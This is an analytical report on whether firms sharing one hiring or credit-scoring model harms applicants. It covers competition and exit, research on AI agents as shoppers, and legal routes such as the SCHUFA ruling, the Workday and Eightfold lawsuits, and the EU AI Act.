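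Another possible complaint is that a shared model gives each person a chance of either 0 or 1, while separate models give most people a chance in between. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared model can include randomness, and that separate models may not. They also question whether fairness requires in-between chances when some candidates are better than others. Even if it does, they argue, a shared model might come closer to the ideal. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first the job for certain is closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin.

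That comparison assumes that the shared model picks the right person and that the separate models do no better than chance. Suppose instead that every model has an 80% chance of picking the stronger candidate, and that a randomly chosen firm fills the job. With many separate models, the stronger candidate's chance is about 80%, ten points below the 90% they deserve. A shared model gives them 100% if it is right, ten points too high, and 0% if it is wrong, 90 points too low. On average it is off by 26 points. Hedden and Raghavan are right that in-between chances aren't automatically fairer, but models of equal accuracy come closer to giving candidates the chances they deserve when firms don't share them.

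### Does sharing make bias against a group worse?

Hedden and Raghavan show that a shared model isn't necessarily more likely to shut out a whole group, even though it seems much more likely that one algorithm will be biased against the group than that 90 will be. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, a shared model leaves a whole group without jobs only if it ranks every member in the bottom ten. With separate models, the group can miss out even if no model ranks its members at the bottom, just as Cara could lose when both firms ranked her second.

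If we know nothing about the models, the risk to any group is the same whether employers share one model or use separate ones. If we know that every available model puts some group at the bottom, sharing guarantees that one group gets no jobs, while separate models might avoid that outcome. If we know that no model is that biased, a shared model can't shut out a whole group, but separate models still could. Hedden and Raghavan think none of these assumptions is clearly more realistic than the others.

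But all three concern the exclusion of an entire group, which is far more extreme than the bias that researchers have found. At pymetrics, about one in ten of the positions tested had a gap large enough to flag for Black applicants. The share was 3% for sales positions and 17% for computing and mathematical ones. If all the employers had used the same model, Black applicants would have faced either the same disadvantage everywhere or no gap large enough to flag, depending on the model. When employers share a biased model, applicants can't avoid the disadvantage by applying elsewhere.

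How much that chance helps applicants depends on whether the separate models have different biases. Eight of the ten language models that Bone and colleagues tested became less favourable to older candidates after post-training, so an older applicant might gain little from moving between them. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that bias is easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single model. A correction would then help applicants at every firm. But this can only happen if outsiders can inspect the model or the vendor looks for the bias itself.

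### Does it matter who gets an interview?

Creel's argument is mostly about software that decides which applications a human will read. Hedden and Raghavan instead study hiring in which algorithms rank everyone and make the final choice. One reason they give for skipping the screening stage is that getting past it is of little use to people who don't get the job. The other is that fully automated hiring is the most extreme form of monoculture, so if it is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

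They also reject Creel's view that people who fail the screening never had a chance at the job. A sports team that misses the play-offs did have a chance at the championship when the season began, and an applicant likewise has a chance while preparing an application or taking an online test. That is true, but it has little bearing on switching. Someone who has already failed at one firm needs a new chance at the next. A team that misses the play-offs at least gets one, because it starts the next season with no defeats.

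The inference from extreme forms to milder ones is also weak. In fully automated hiring, the fixed number of jobs limits how many people can go without one. The number who never get an interview has no such limit, as Kim and colleagues' simulation shows. And interviews affect who gets the jobs, because interviewers can learn information the screening model didn't have.

Suppose a strong candidate applies to ten firms. A screening model has a 50% chance of rejecting her, and each firm that interviews her has a 20% chance of offering her a job. If the firms share one model, she has a 50% chance of getting no interviews and about a 45% chance of getting at least one offer. If each firm has its own model with independent errors, her chance of an offer rises to 65%. Someone else may lose the job she gets, so the total number of people hired needn't change, but with separate models some firms will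 almost certainly have interviewed her before deciding.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that screening matters if it changes who gets jobs, and that an interview can give people practice and confidence. Their disagreement with Creel is therefore narrower than it looks, and much of it depends on how much interviewers learn. If interviewers mostly repeat the model's judgement, more interviews will achieve little. But if they can recognise good candidates whom the model misjudged, setting the interview stage aside leaves out one of the main ways a second application could help.

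### What do different models find out?

Hedden and Raghavan's biggest concession is that several equally good models together contain more information than any one of them. In their simulations of 1,000 candidates, firms with separate models hired better people than firms that shared a single model of the same quality. They note that this advantage shrinks as the models' errors become more alike. A shared model that pooled all the separate estimates did slightly better still, though they doubt that building one would always be practical. A later section discusses pooling.

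Hedden and Raghavan find another problem with shared information more compelling. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people who all see the same record will abandon it, so they will get no new evidence to correct the mistake. If they belong to separate groups that see only their own results, at least one group may keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, shared information is more likely to leave a society unable to tell which option is best.

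They expect the problem to be milder in practice. Large platforms deliberately try uncertain options, and people's differing tastes produce some variety. In hiring, firms can't all employ the same person, so most have to go further down the list and find out how less obvious candidates perform. But in their simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, separate models still did better than an ordinary shared one.

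Hedden and Raghavan expect lenders to learn about uncertain borrowers in the same way, because they treat lending as a fixed-capacity decision too. But if banks lend to everyone above a cutoff score, they never need to try applicants below it. They can go on refusing people like the electrician for years without finding out which of them would have repaid. A shared model's mistakes would then last longest in the kind of market where sharing also shuts out the most people.

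## Does the threat of leaving make firms correct a shared model?

Competition might still correct a shared model's mistakes, because firms that treat people badly should lose business. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman examined when competition has this effect.

Hirschman argued that when a firm's quality slips, its customers can leave, which he calls exit, or complain, which he calls voice. He thought exit disciplined a firm best when it had both alert and inert customers. The alert ones warn the firm by leaving early, while the inert ones keep it in business long enough to recover.

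Hirschman then describes a market in which exit fails to correct firms. If quality falls at every firm in an industry, each firm loses some unhappy customers and picks up some of its rivals'. Sales hold steady, so managers don't notice the problem. Customers may try one brand after another for years before they realise that all of them have the same fault. Hirschman suggests that a monopoly might serve these customers better, because they would stop searching and complain to the one firm that could respond.

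### Swapping unhappy customers

Suppose two motor insurers each have 10,000 customers and use the same pricing model, which overcharges 500 careful drivers at each firm. Every year, 200 of the overcharged drivers at each firm switch to the other. If only one insurer had the faulty model, it would lose 200 customers a year and might ask why. Because both have it, each insurer replaces the 200 customers it loses with 200 from the other and still has 10,000.

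The swap hides the fault, but insurers still have a reason to fix it. An insurer that found the mistake some other way and corrected its own prices would keep its careful drivers and attract those leaving its rival.

In *Exit Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman tested Hirschman's ideas using tweets to major US airlines. People tweeted more when punctuality got worse, especially in markets where the airline operated a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers in those markets. This fits the idea that people complain more, and firms listen more, when leaving is difficult.

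A shared model makes complaints less likely to reach the vendor responsible for it. The electrician sees many banks, so trying the next one seems easier than arguing with the last. But the banks rely on only a few vendors, and she probably doesn't know which one scored her.

### A lost borrower leaves no trace

The overcharged drivers at least have premiums to withdraw. The electrician has nothing to take away from a bank that never lent to her.

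Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and lends to 600 people, of whom 18 default, a rate of 3%. Of the 400 people it refused, 150 would have repaid, but the bank's accounts don't show this. Now suppose the model gets worse and refuses another 50 good borrowers. The same 18 people default out of 550, so the default rate rises to 3.3%. A manager who looks only at that rate might conclude that the bank should be stricter.

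Employers also see how the people they hired perform, but rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

A firm can discover some of these mistakes when other firms decide differently. A bank, for example, could check credit records to see whether people it refused later repaid loans from other lenders. In the earlier example with five banks and an error correlation of 0.5, about 65 of every 100 good applicants refused by the first bank would get a loan from one of the other four. Their repayments would be evidence against the first bank's model. If all five banks shared one model, they would all refuse the same 100 people, and there would be no repayments to reveal the mistakes.

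### Who can change the model?

A bank that discovers the mistake may be unable to correct it. It can lower its cut-off or let loan officers overrule the score, but the vendor controls how the model treats uneven income. Few firms told the Bank of England that they knew their vendors' systems well, and many would therefore struggle even to say what needed changing.

The bank can threaten to leave the vendor, and the vendor should care because the bank pays it. The electrician doesn't pay the vendor, so her interests count only as far as the bank shares them, and the bank has much less at stake. If the bank wrongly refused 50 loans that would each have made it £600, it lost £30,000, which could easily be less than the cost of replacing a scoring system. The electrician, though, may need her loan to take on work.

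If the vendor corrects the shared model, every client gets the correction. The bank that found the fault has then paid for the investigation without gaining an advantage over its rivals, unless the vendor agrees to give it a private version. This reduces the reward that the insurer in the earlier example could expect.

Vendors sometimes fix their products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that face-analysis systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the systems for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

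Competition may have contributed, since the audit let buyers compare named rivals, but the pressure came from publicity, which is closer to voice than to exit. The same seems true of HireVue, which announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces in video interviews. Campaigners had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and the company said the facial data added little to its predictions. It is hard to find a documented case in which rejected applicants made a vendor correct its model just by going elsewhere.

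### How often do people leave?

Even people who can leave usually stay. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated retail banking and reported in 2016 that only about 3% of personal customers changed bank in a year, although switching would have saved the average customer £92 a year. Many thought switching would be difficult and bring little benefit. Heavy overdraft users had more to gain, but they couldn't be sure that a new bank would give them an overdraft. Doubt about being accepted can therefore keep people with a bank that treats them badly.

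Exit can work even when few customers switch, because in Hirschman's account only some customers need to be alert. A firm that can't tell which customers are alert has to treat everyone well to keep the alert ones. But the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that some insurers used complex pricing methods to identify customers who were likely to renew, then raised their prices year after year. It estimated that 6 million home and motor policyholders were paying high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk. Alert customers got good deals, but their readiness to leave didn't protect the others. Since January 2022, the regulator has banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones.

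### Can better models leave more people unserved?

In theory, competing firms have a reason to look for people whom their rivals serve badly. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this incentive may weaken as the firms' models improve. In the paper's main model, providers share the same information about users and choose predictions to win as many users as possible. Each user picks at random among the providers that get their case right.

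In a musical version of their simplest example, three apps each recommend either pop or jazz, and 60% of users want pop. At first the apps know nothing about individual users. If all three recommend pop, each wins a third of the market. An app that changes to jazz wins the 40% who want it, so one of them will change. Each app is then wrong about many users, but everyone can find one that suits them.

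The apps then learn whether each user is young or old. Half the users are young, and 80% of them want pop. Among older users, 60% want jazz. The lowest error rate a single app could achieve falls from 40% to 30%. The apps still split on older users, with two recommending jazz and one pop. All three recommend pop to young users, because an app that chose jazz would win only 20% of them instead of a third. Young jazz fans, who make up 10% of all users, now have no app that suits them.

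With m equally well-known providers and two possible answers, some provider will serve a minority only if that minority makes up more than 1/m of the people the models can't tell apart. This threshold falls from a third with three providers to a tenth with ten. When reputations differ, a small challenger that would win only 10% of users by copying a larger rival gains by serving any minority larger than 10%. But the larger firm then has a reason to copy it, so neither settles on one choice and some users still lose out.

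Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in experiments on sorting images. With five or eight competing providers, users did better when the providers built on AlexNet, an older image model, than when they built on the more accurate ResNet50. With three or four, users did better with ResNet50.

Lending differs from music recommendation in a way that makes things worse for the electrician. Pop fans don't want jazz recommendations, but people who can't repay still want loans. If only 20% of the applicants who look like her to the shared model would repay, a bank that accepted them all would also lend to the 80% who wouldn't. To accept her without them, it would need information that the model doesn't supply.

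### The reward for being different

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about people who use AI to produce things such as writing and art. If two of them make the same thing, they split the demand for it, so each has a reason to make something different.

In one example, two producers can each make a product worth 3 or a product worth 2. If both make the first, they get 1.5 each and nobody makes the second. Raghavan shows that when competing producers follow the same strategy, each makes the first product 80% of the time. Total value would be highest if each made it 60% of the time. The average total value is 3.6 under competition, compared with 3 if both always make the first product and 3.8 with the best mix. Competition therefore recovers most, but not all, of the value lost when both always make the first product.

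Raghavan also had language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a category that begins with a given letter. In the main experiments, players who gave the same answer shared the points. Llama 3.1 was best for a single player, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5. But Phi 3.5 could produce a wider range of valid answers, and with enough players, most did better by choosing it. A model that looks worse on its own can win customers because it differs from the others.

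A lender could profit in the same way from borrowers who would repay but whom every other lender refuses, since it would have them to itself. Raghavan's producers know what each product is worth, but a lender doesn't know which refused applicants would repay. Finding out could mean risking money on loans that its model predicts will fail.

### When leaving makes the model worse

When users leave, a firm can even lose the data it needs to improve. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services that regularly retrain their models on their current users. People whom the model serves badly are more likely to leave, so the next version learns from fewer people like them and may serve that group even worse.

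In one simulation, two groups start with the same number of users, and the model serves both well. By chance, one group loses slightly more users. Retraining then fits the model to the larger group, which drives away more of the smaller one without anyone intending it. In most runs, the model's accuracy for the smaller group falls rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining.

The firm's own figures may hide this. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve while the badly served group shrinks. Suppose a service has 900 users with a 5% error rate and 100 with a 30% error rate, for an average of 7.5%. If 80 of the second group leave and the error rate for the remaining 20 rises to 40%, the average falls to about 5.8%, which looks like progress to the manager.

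Hashimoto and colleagues also tested software that suggests the next word as people type. They collected feedback from 1,000 users who copied out tweets in either African-American or standard American English, then used it to simulate who would stay. Training the software to reduce its largest errors, instead of its average error, raised the estimated share of the minority group who would stay from 70% to 85%. The researchers consider this method unsuitable for loan decisions, partly because the people it protects may not belong to groups that have suffered discrimination.

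A shared model could be an advantage here. If a vendor trains one model on data from all its clients, people who switch between those clients stay in the data. They drop out only if they leave the market or go to a firm that doesn't use the model. But this helps only people whom at least one firm has accepted.

### Could AI agents do the switching?

Software may soon make it much easier to leave a provider, as the Mills Review expects. In its *Response to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Review* (2026), the UK consumer group Which? says that software agents could compare providers instantly, track rates and switch at the best moment. That would reduce the customer inertia that insurers exploited. Which? also warns that an agent might promote products that earn commission, and that people who don't share their data could lose out.

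When AI agents choose firms for customers, the threat of leaving can discipline those firms only if the agents reward the better ones. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or contractors. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome when they were given the three businesses that best matched a request. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse when they had more options. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

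Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. They tended to accept the first offer, which gave businesses that replied quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Such customers would give businesses a reason to reply faster, whatever the quality of their service.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave shopping agents a page of eight products and asked them to choose one. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a particular fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler attracted no purchases. All three agents favoured products in the top row, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

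An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row and substantially changed which products it bought. A firm that lost customers after such an update could easily misread the cause, since its own service might be as good as before. Firms can also get agents to buy more from them without improving their products. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description, the product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments.

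These experiments used models from 2025, and today's are far more capable. Newer models in the study by Allouah and colleagues already made fewer simple mistakes, such as overlooking the cheapest of several identical products. Imperfect agents might also help their users. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a theoretical model in which agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

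### Would the agents all leave together?

Agents built on a few foundation models might make the same choices for millions of people. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) raises this concern about agents that manage people's investments. It cites research in which language models extrapolated from recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasters did. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that similar training may help agents coordinate on one choice but hinder them when they would do better to make different choices.

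Sharing a model doesn't guarantee that agents will follow each other, though. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents could trade on their own information or follow the crowd. Agents told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when it was profitable, but passed up most of those opportunities. They also made more unprofitable crowd-following trades than agents without that instruction. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) adds that agents can differ because of their settings and users' preferences, and leaves open whether shared models will make consumers' choices more alike.

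Some herding could help discipline banks. A bank may not notice a few customers drifting away over a year, but it would notice if a popular agent moved a tenth of them in a week. However, the agents would have to react to how many good applicants a bank wrongly refuses, and the interest rates and customer ratings they can easily compare don't show that.

A company whose agent applied for loans on behalf of many people could learn things that no single applicant knows, such as which lenders accept self-employed people with uneven incomes. It could send a self-employed electrician to one of those lenders, and the other banks might eventually notice that they were losing business. But if every lender used the same model, the agent would learn only that people like her get refused. It might then stop applying for them, and the banks would no longer see the applications they had been turning down.

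## Can the law reach the shared supplier?

The law can require a vendor to treat the electrician better even when the vendor has no commercial reason to. But many legal duties fall only on the deployer, and those duties can fail to address a fault that every deployer shares.

Suppose 10,000 good borrowers each apply to the same five banks, and a regulator makes every bank audit its decisions. Each audit shows that the bank wrongly refused 200 of them, or 2%. If the banks' errors are independent, almost certainly all 10,000 borrowers can get a loan somewhere. If the banks share a model, the same 200 people are refused by all five. The audits would show the same error rate in both cases. A bank that wanted to make fewer wrongful refusals would need help from the vendor, which controls the model.

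### When the score counts as the decision

EU data protection law offers one way to reach the shared supplier. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Firms relying on the contract or consent exception must still let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

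On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied this article to SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but not the weights it used. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court disagreed. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the bureau reached the score.

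The ruling lets people take their case to the company whose score several banks may be using. It doesn't ban credit scoring, because a bureau can still rely on one of the exceptions. Whether it applies also depends on how each lender uses the score. If a bank gives real weight to the electrician's order book, the score may no longer count as the decision, but she also needs the ruling less. She would be worse off with a bank that added a token human check, because she would have to show how much the score had affected the decision, and the bank holds most of that evidence.

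In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula isn't. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

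Such an explanation could help the electrician choose where to apply next. If she learned that she would have had a good score if the same annual income had arrived in equal monthly amounts, she could look for a lender that doesn't use that score. But the ruling concerns explanations, and a bureau can explain a poor prediction clearly without having to change it.

### Does a hiring vendor answer for its clients' rejections?

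The leading U.S. case on vendors' liability concerns hiring. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him. One rejection allegedly came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He also alleges that they incorporate pymetrics. The court has not decided whether any tool discriminated against him.

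In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead. US discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. Lin held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had handed it the traditional task of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview, as Mobley alleged. She rejected his separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

Lin gave the hypothetical example of a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling its clients. The clients haven't discriminated intentionally because they don't know what the tool does. Unless the vendor is liable as their agent, nobody seems to be liable for intentional discrimination.

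But the vendor isn't responsible for everything that happens in its software. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, describes the court's comparison with a spreadsheet, whose maker doesn't become an employer's agent when the employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40. In May 2025, the court let applicants aged 40 and over join Mobley's age claim, but only if Workday's AI had assessed them, which excludes anyone screened solely by criteria an employer chose. Many rejections will involve both the vendor's score and the employer's cut-off, and the court put off deciding which of them caused any disparity.

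Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," according to HR Dive.

In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report that she held Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. The claims can include applicants from other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in California. This is the most direct route to holding a shared supplier liable in the case so far, although Lin was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed applicants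 to bring age claims based on a tool's effects.

The latest dispute is over whether people can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday opposed a class action and asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that no evidence shows its AI assessed most of the people who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

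Workday also argues that two companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer configures them. This raises much the same question as whether these employers form a monoculture at all. A court can sensibly judge a model once if it treats older applicants the same way at hundreds of employers. If every employer's version behaves differently, there may be no common fault to judge, but an applicant also has a better chance elsewhere.

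Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. That is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most job applications end that way. A useful comparison would need the rates of these outcomes for similar applicants at both kinds of employer.

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data for such a comparison. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The judge also ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected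 the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to Strydom, the court found in July that the applicant data was stored in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts barred it from freely accessing.

Even if the plaintiffs win, discrimination law won't cover every shared mistake. It protects people from unfair treatment linked to traits such as race, age and disability. An uneven income isn't one of those traits, so the electrician would have to show that penalising it harmed a protected group.

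### Is a match score a credit report?

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another hiring vendor, in January 2026 under credit-reporting law, which protects people regardless of race or age. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that Eightfold gathers information from social media and other online sources, uses it to rank candidates for large employers, and gives those candidates no chance to correct mistakes. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before any human reads their applications.

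The plaintiffs argue that the resulting match score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, even though the score has nothing to do with credit. If they are right, an employer would have to show an applicant the report before using it to reject them, and Eightfold would have to investigate any information the applicant disputed.

By April 2026 the case had moved to federal court, and Eightfold asked the court that month to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that the Act doesn't cover its software, which analyses information that applicants provide and is made for employers' internal use. In October, Jordan Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described the case as a test of whether the Act covers AI hiring scores. No ruling on the motion seems to have been reported.

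The disputed facts also affect how useful a correction would be. If Eightfold maintains one profile of each person and uses it for many employers, correcting that profile once could help with all of them. If it analyses each employer's applications separately, as it suggests in its defence, an applicant might have to correct the same mistake at every employer. Either way, requesting a correction works best for a factual error, such as a job the person never held, because it is much harder to show that a low match score is inaccurate.

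### Who has to fix a system under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. In this report's terms, that is usually the vendor. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants generally count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document how the system works and monitor it after sale. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must correct, withdraw or disable the system and tell the deployers, so one repair can reach every client.

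Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious problems. Banks that use AI to assess creditworthiness must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, while most private employers don't have to. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation, but the deployer has to provide it, which could bring back the problem that the SCHUFA ruling addressed.

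These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. It also changed the rules for companies further up the supply chain. If a bank turns a general AI system into a credit-scoring tool, the bank can become the tool's provider. The original supplier must then tell the bank about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it access for testing. But the supplier does not have this duty if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

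A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help it will give. This applies even to open-source foundation models. If ten vendors build on one foundation model, each can ask the model's maker about the same weakness, but nobody has to combine their findings.

The Act covers the supplier, but for hiring and credit systems the supplier normally carries out its own assessment before sale, without an outside body. A system can meet every requirement and still give too little credit to people with uneven incomes. Suppliers must consider, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems. Under that rule, a regulator could ask a supplier to study repeated refusals, but the Act doesn't specifically require it.

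### Does one correction reach every firm?

When the shared fault is in the data, rights to correct records allow the error to be fixed at its source. In the United States, a lender that investigates a dispute and finds that it reported something wrong must tell every national credit bureau to which it sent the information. But if one bureau mistakenly put a stranger's debt on the electrician's file, that bureau has to correct only its own records.

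A correction also changes future reports more reliably than past decisions. The electrician can ask a bureau to notify lenders that received her report in the previous six months, or employers that received it in the previous two years, but those recipients don't have to reconsider her application. The GDPR goes a little further. A company that corrects someone's data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, even if the person doesn't ask, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

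Court cases show how a correction can fail to spread. In *Panchenko v. Comenity Capital Bank*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a man claims that an identity thief ran up a debt in his name. The bank reported the debt to all three credit bureaus, and he sued after his disputes failed. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a different case, in which a card company had credited late fees and interest back to a customer. She alleges that her credit report kept showing a growing debt. A judge refused to dismiss her claim that three credit reporting agencies hadn't investigated properly, but hasn't decided whether she is right.

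California's privacy law also lets people correct their data. A business that accepts a correction must pass it on to the contractors that handle the data on its behalf. If a hiring vendor keeps each client's records in a separate account, as Workday does, correcting a mistake at one employer may leave the same mistake at another.

### What does a human reviewer see?

Human review can help the electrician even when her record is accurate. Suppose a shared model refuses 100 good borrowers at all five banks. Reviewers at each bank then read documents such as order books and recognise half of the good borrowers they see. If they judge independently, 50 people still have no loan after the first bank's review, but only about three have none after the fifth, so human review has made switching useful again. If the reviewers see only the original score and always follow it, all 100 remain without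 a loan.

Real reviewers will fall somewhere in between. Bommasani and colleagues cite some research in which following algorithms' recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and other research in which people discriminated more when they had such recommendations. European data protection regulators say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. That data would include any order book the electrician sent.

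Businesses must comply with California's new rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business can avoid them by having a person review the output together with other relevant information, provided that person understands the output and has the authority to change the decision. Merely approving each score wouldn't be enough.

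Where the rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who considers the information they provide and can overturn the result. Employers can also refuse opt-outs in some hiring decisions if their tool works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The privacy law behind the rules excludes much of the data covered by credit-reporting and financial-privacy laws, so the rules will probably help job applicants more than borrowers.

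Colorado has moved away from regulating the supplier. Its 2024 AI law would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed that law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care but still requires developers to give deployers information about their systems. After an adverse decision, people can ask the deployer to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the case, where that is commercially reasonable.

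| Right | Does one use of it reach other firms? | Must a reviewer look beyond the score? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit-report dispute | Yes, through later reports from the corrected file | No right to a human review of the loan decision |
| GDPR correction | Yes, the company must normally tell recipients | No human review of the decision |
| GDPR Article 22 | Possibly, if the company that produced the score changes it | Yes, according to regulators' guidance |
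| California opt-out or appeal | No, it covers one business's decision | Yes, on appeal |
| Colorado human review | No, it covers one deployer's decision | The review must be meaningful |

Article 22 has the widest potential reach because of the SCHUFA ruling. If a person at the credit bureau reviews the electrician's case and raises her score, every bank that later requests it may treat her better. But other self-employed people would benefit only if the bureau also changed its model.

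### Could a supervisor see refusals across firms?

Someone first has to notice that several firms are refusing the same people. The firms' separate totals can't show this, so a supervisor has to link the firms' decisions about each person.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that US employment regulators can't do this with their usual data, because larger employers report the make-up of their workforces as anonymous totals. Regulators' powers also mainly cover discrimination against protected groups, so they may have no authority to investigate when a model repeatedly rejects people for other reasons. Measures of market concentration don't help either, since one vendor's models may disagree with each other and rival vendors' models may reject the same people.

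They propose that regulators measure racial gaps separately for each position. Combining positions can hide large gaps, as the pymetrics records showed. This proposal may conflict with New York City's guidance on its hiring-algorithm law, which seems to let auditors combine data from many employers. They also propose that regulators use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which may already link one person's applications. Agencies would monitor how many employers depend on the same algorithms, and legislators would consider giving independent researchers a legal right to data. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

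A legal right may be necessary because publishing critical findings could make vendors less willing to share data voluntarily. pymetrics had agreed that it couldn't edit or veto the research, but other vendors may now be reluctant to accept the same terms.

Linking decisions creates a privacy risk. A database of everyone's refusals would be a new shared record that lenders or employers would have reason to want. Credit files don't currently show refusals. If refusals leaked, one bank's mistake could influence the next bank's decision even when the two used different models.

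Supervisors could reduce this risk by having each firm replace names with codes, using a secret key that only a separate body controlled. The supervisors would receive a code, the firm, the date and the outcome, and publish only totals. But removing names doesn't make people anonymous, because very few people apply to the same ten employers in the same month. Someone who knew where a person had applied could probably pick out their record.

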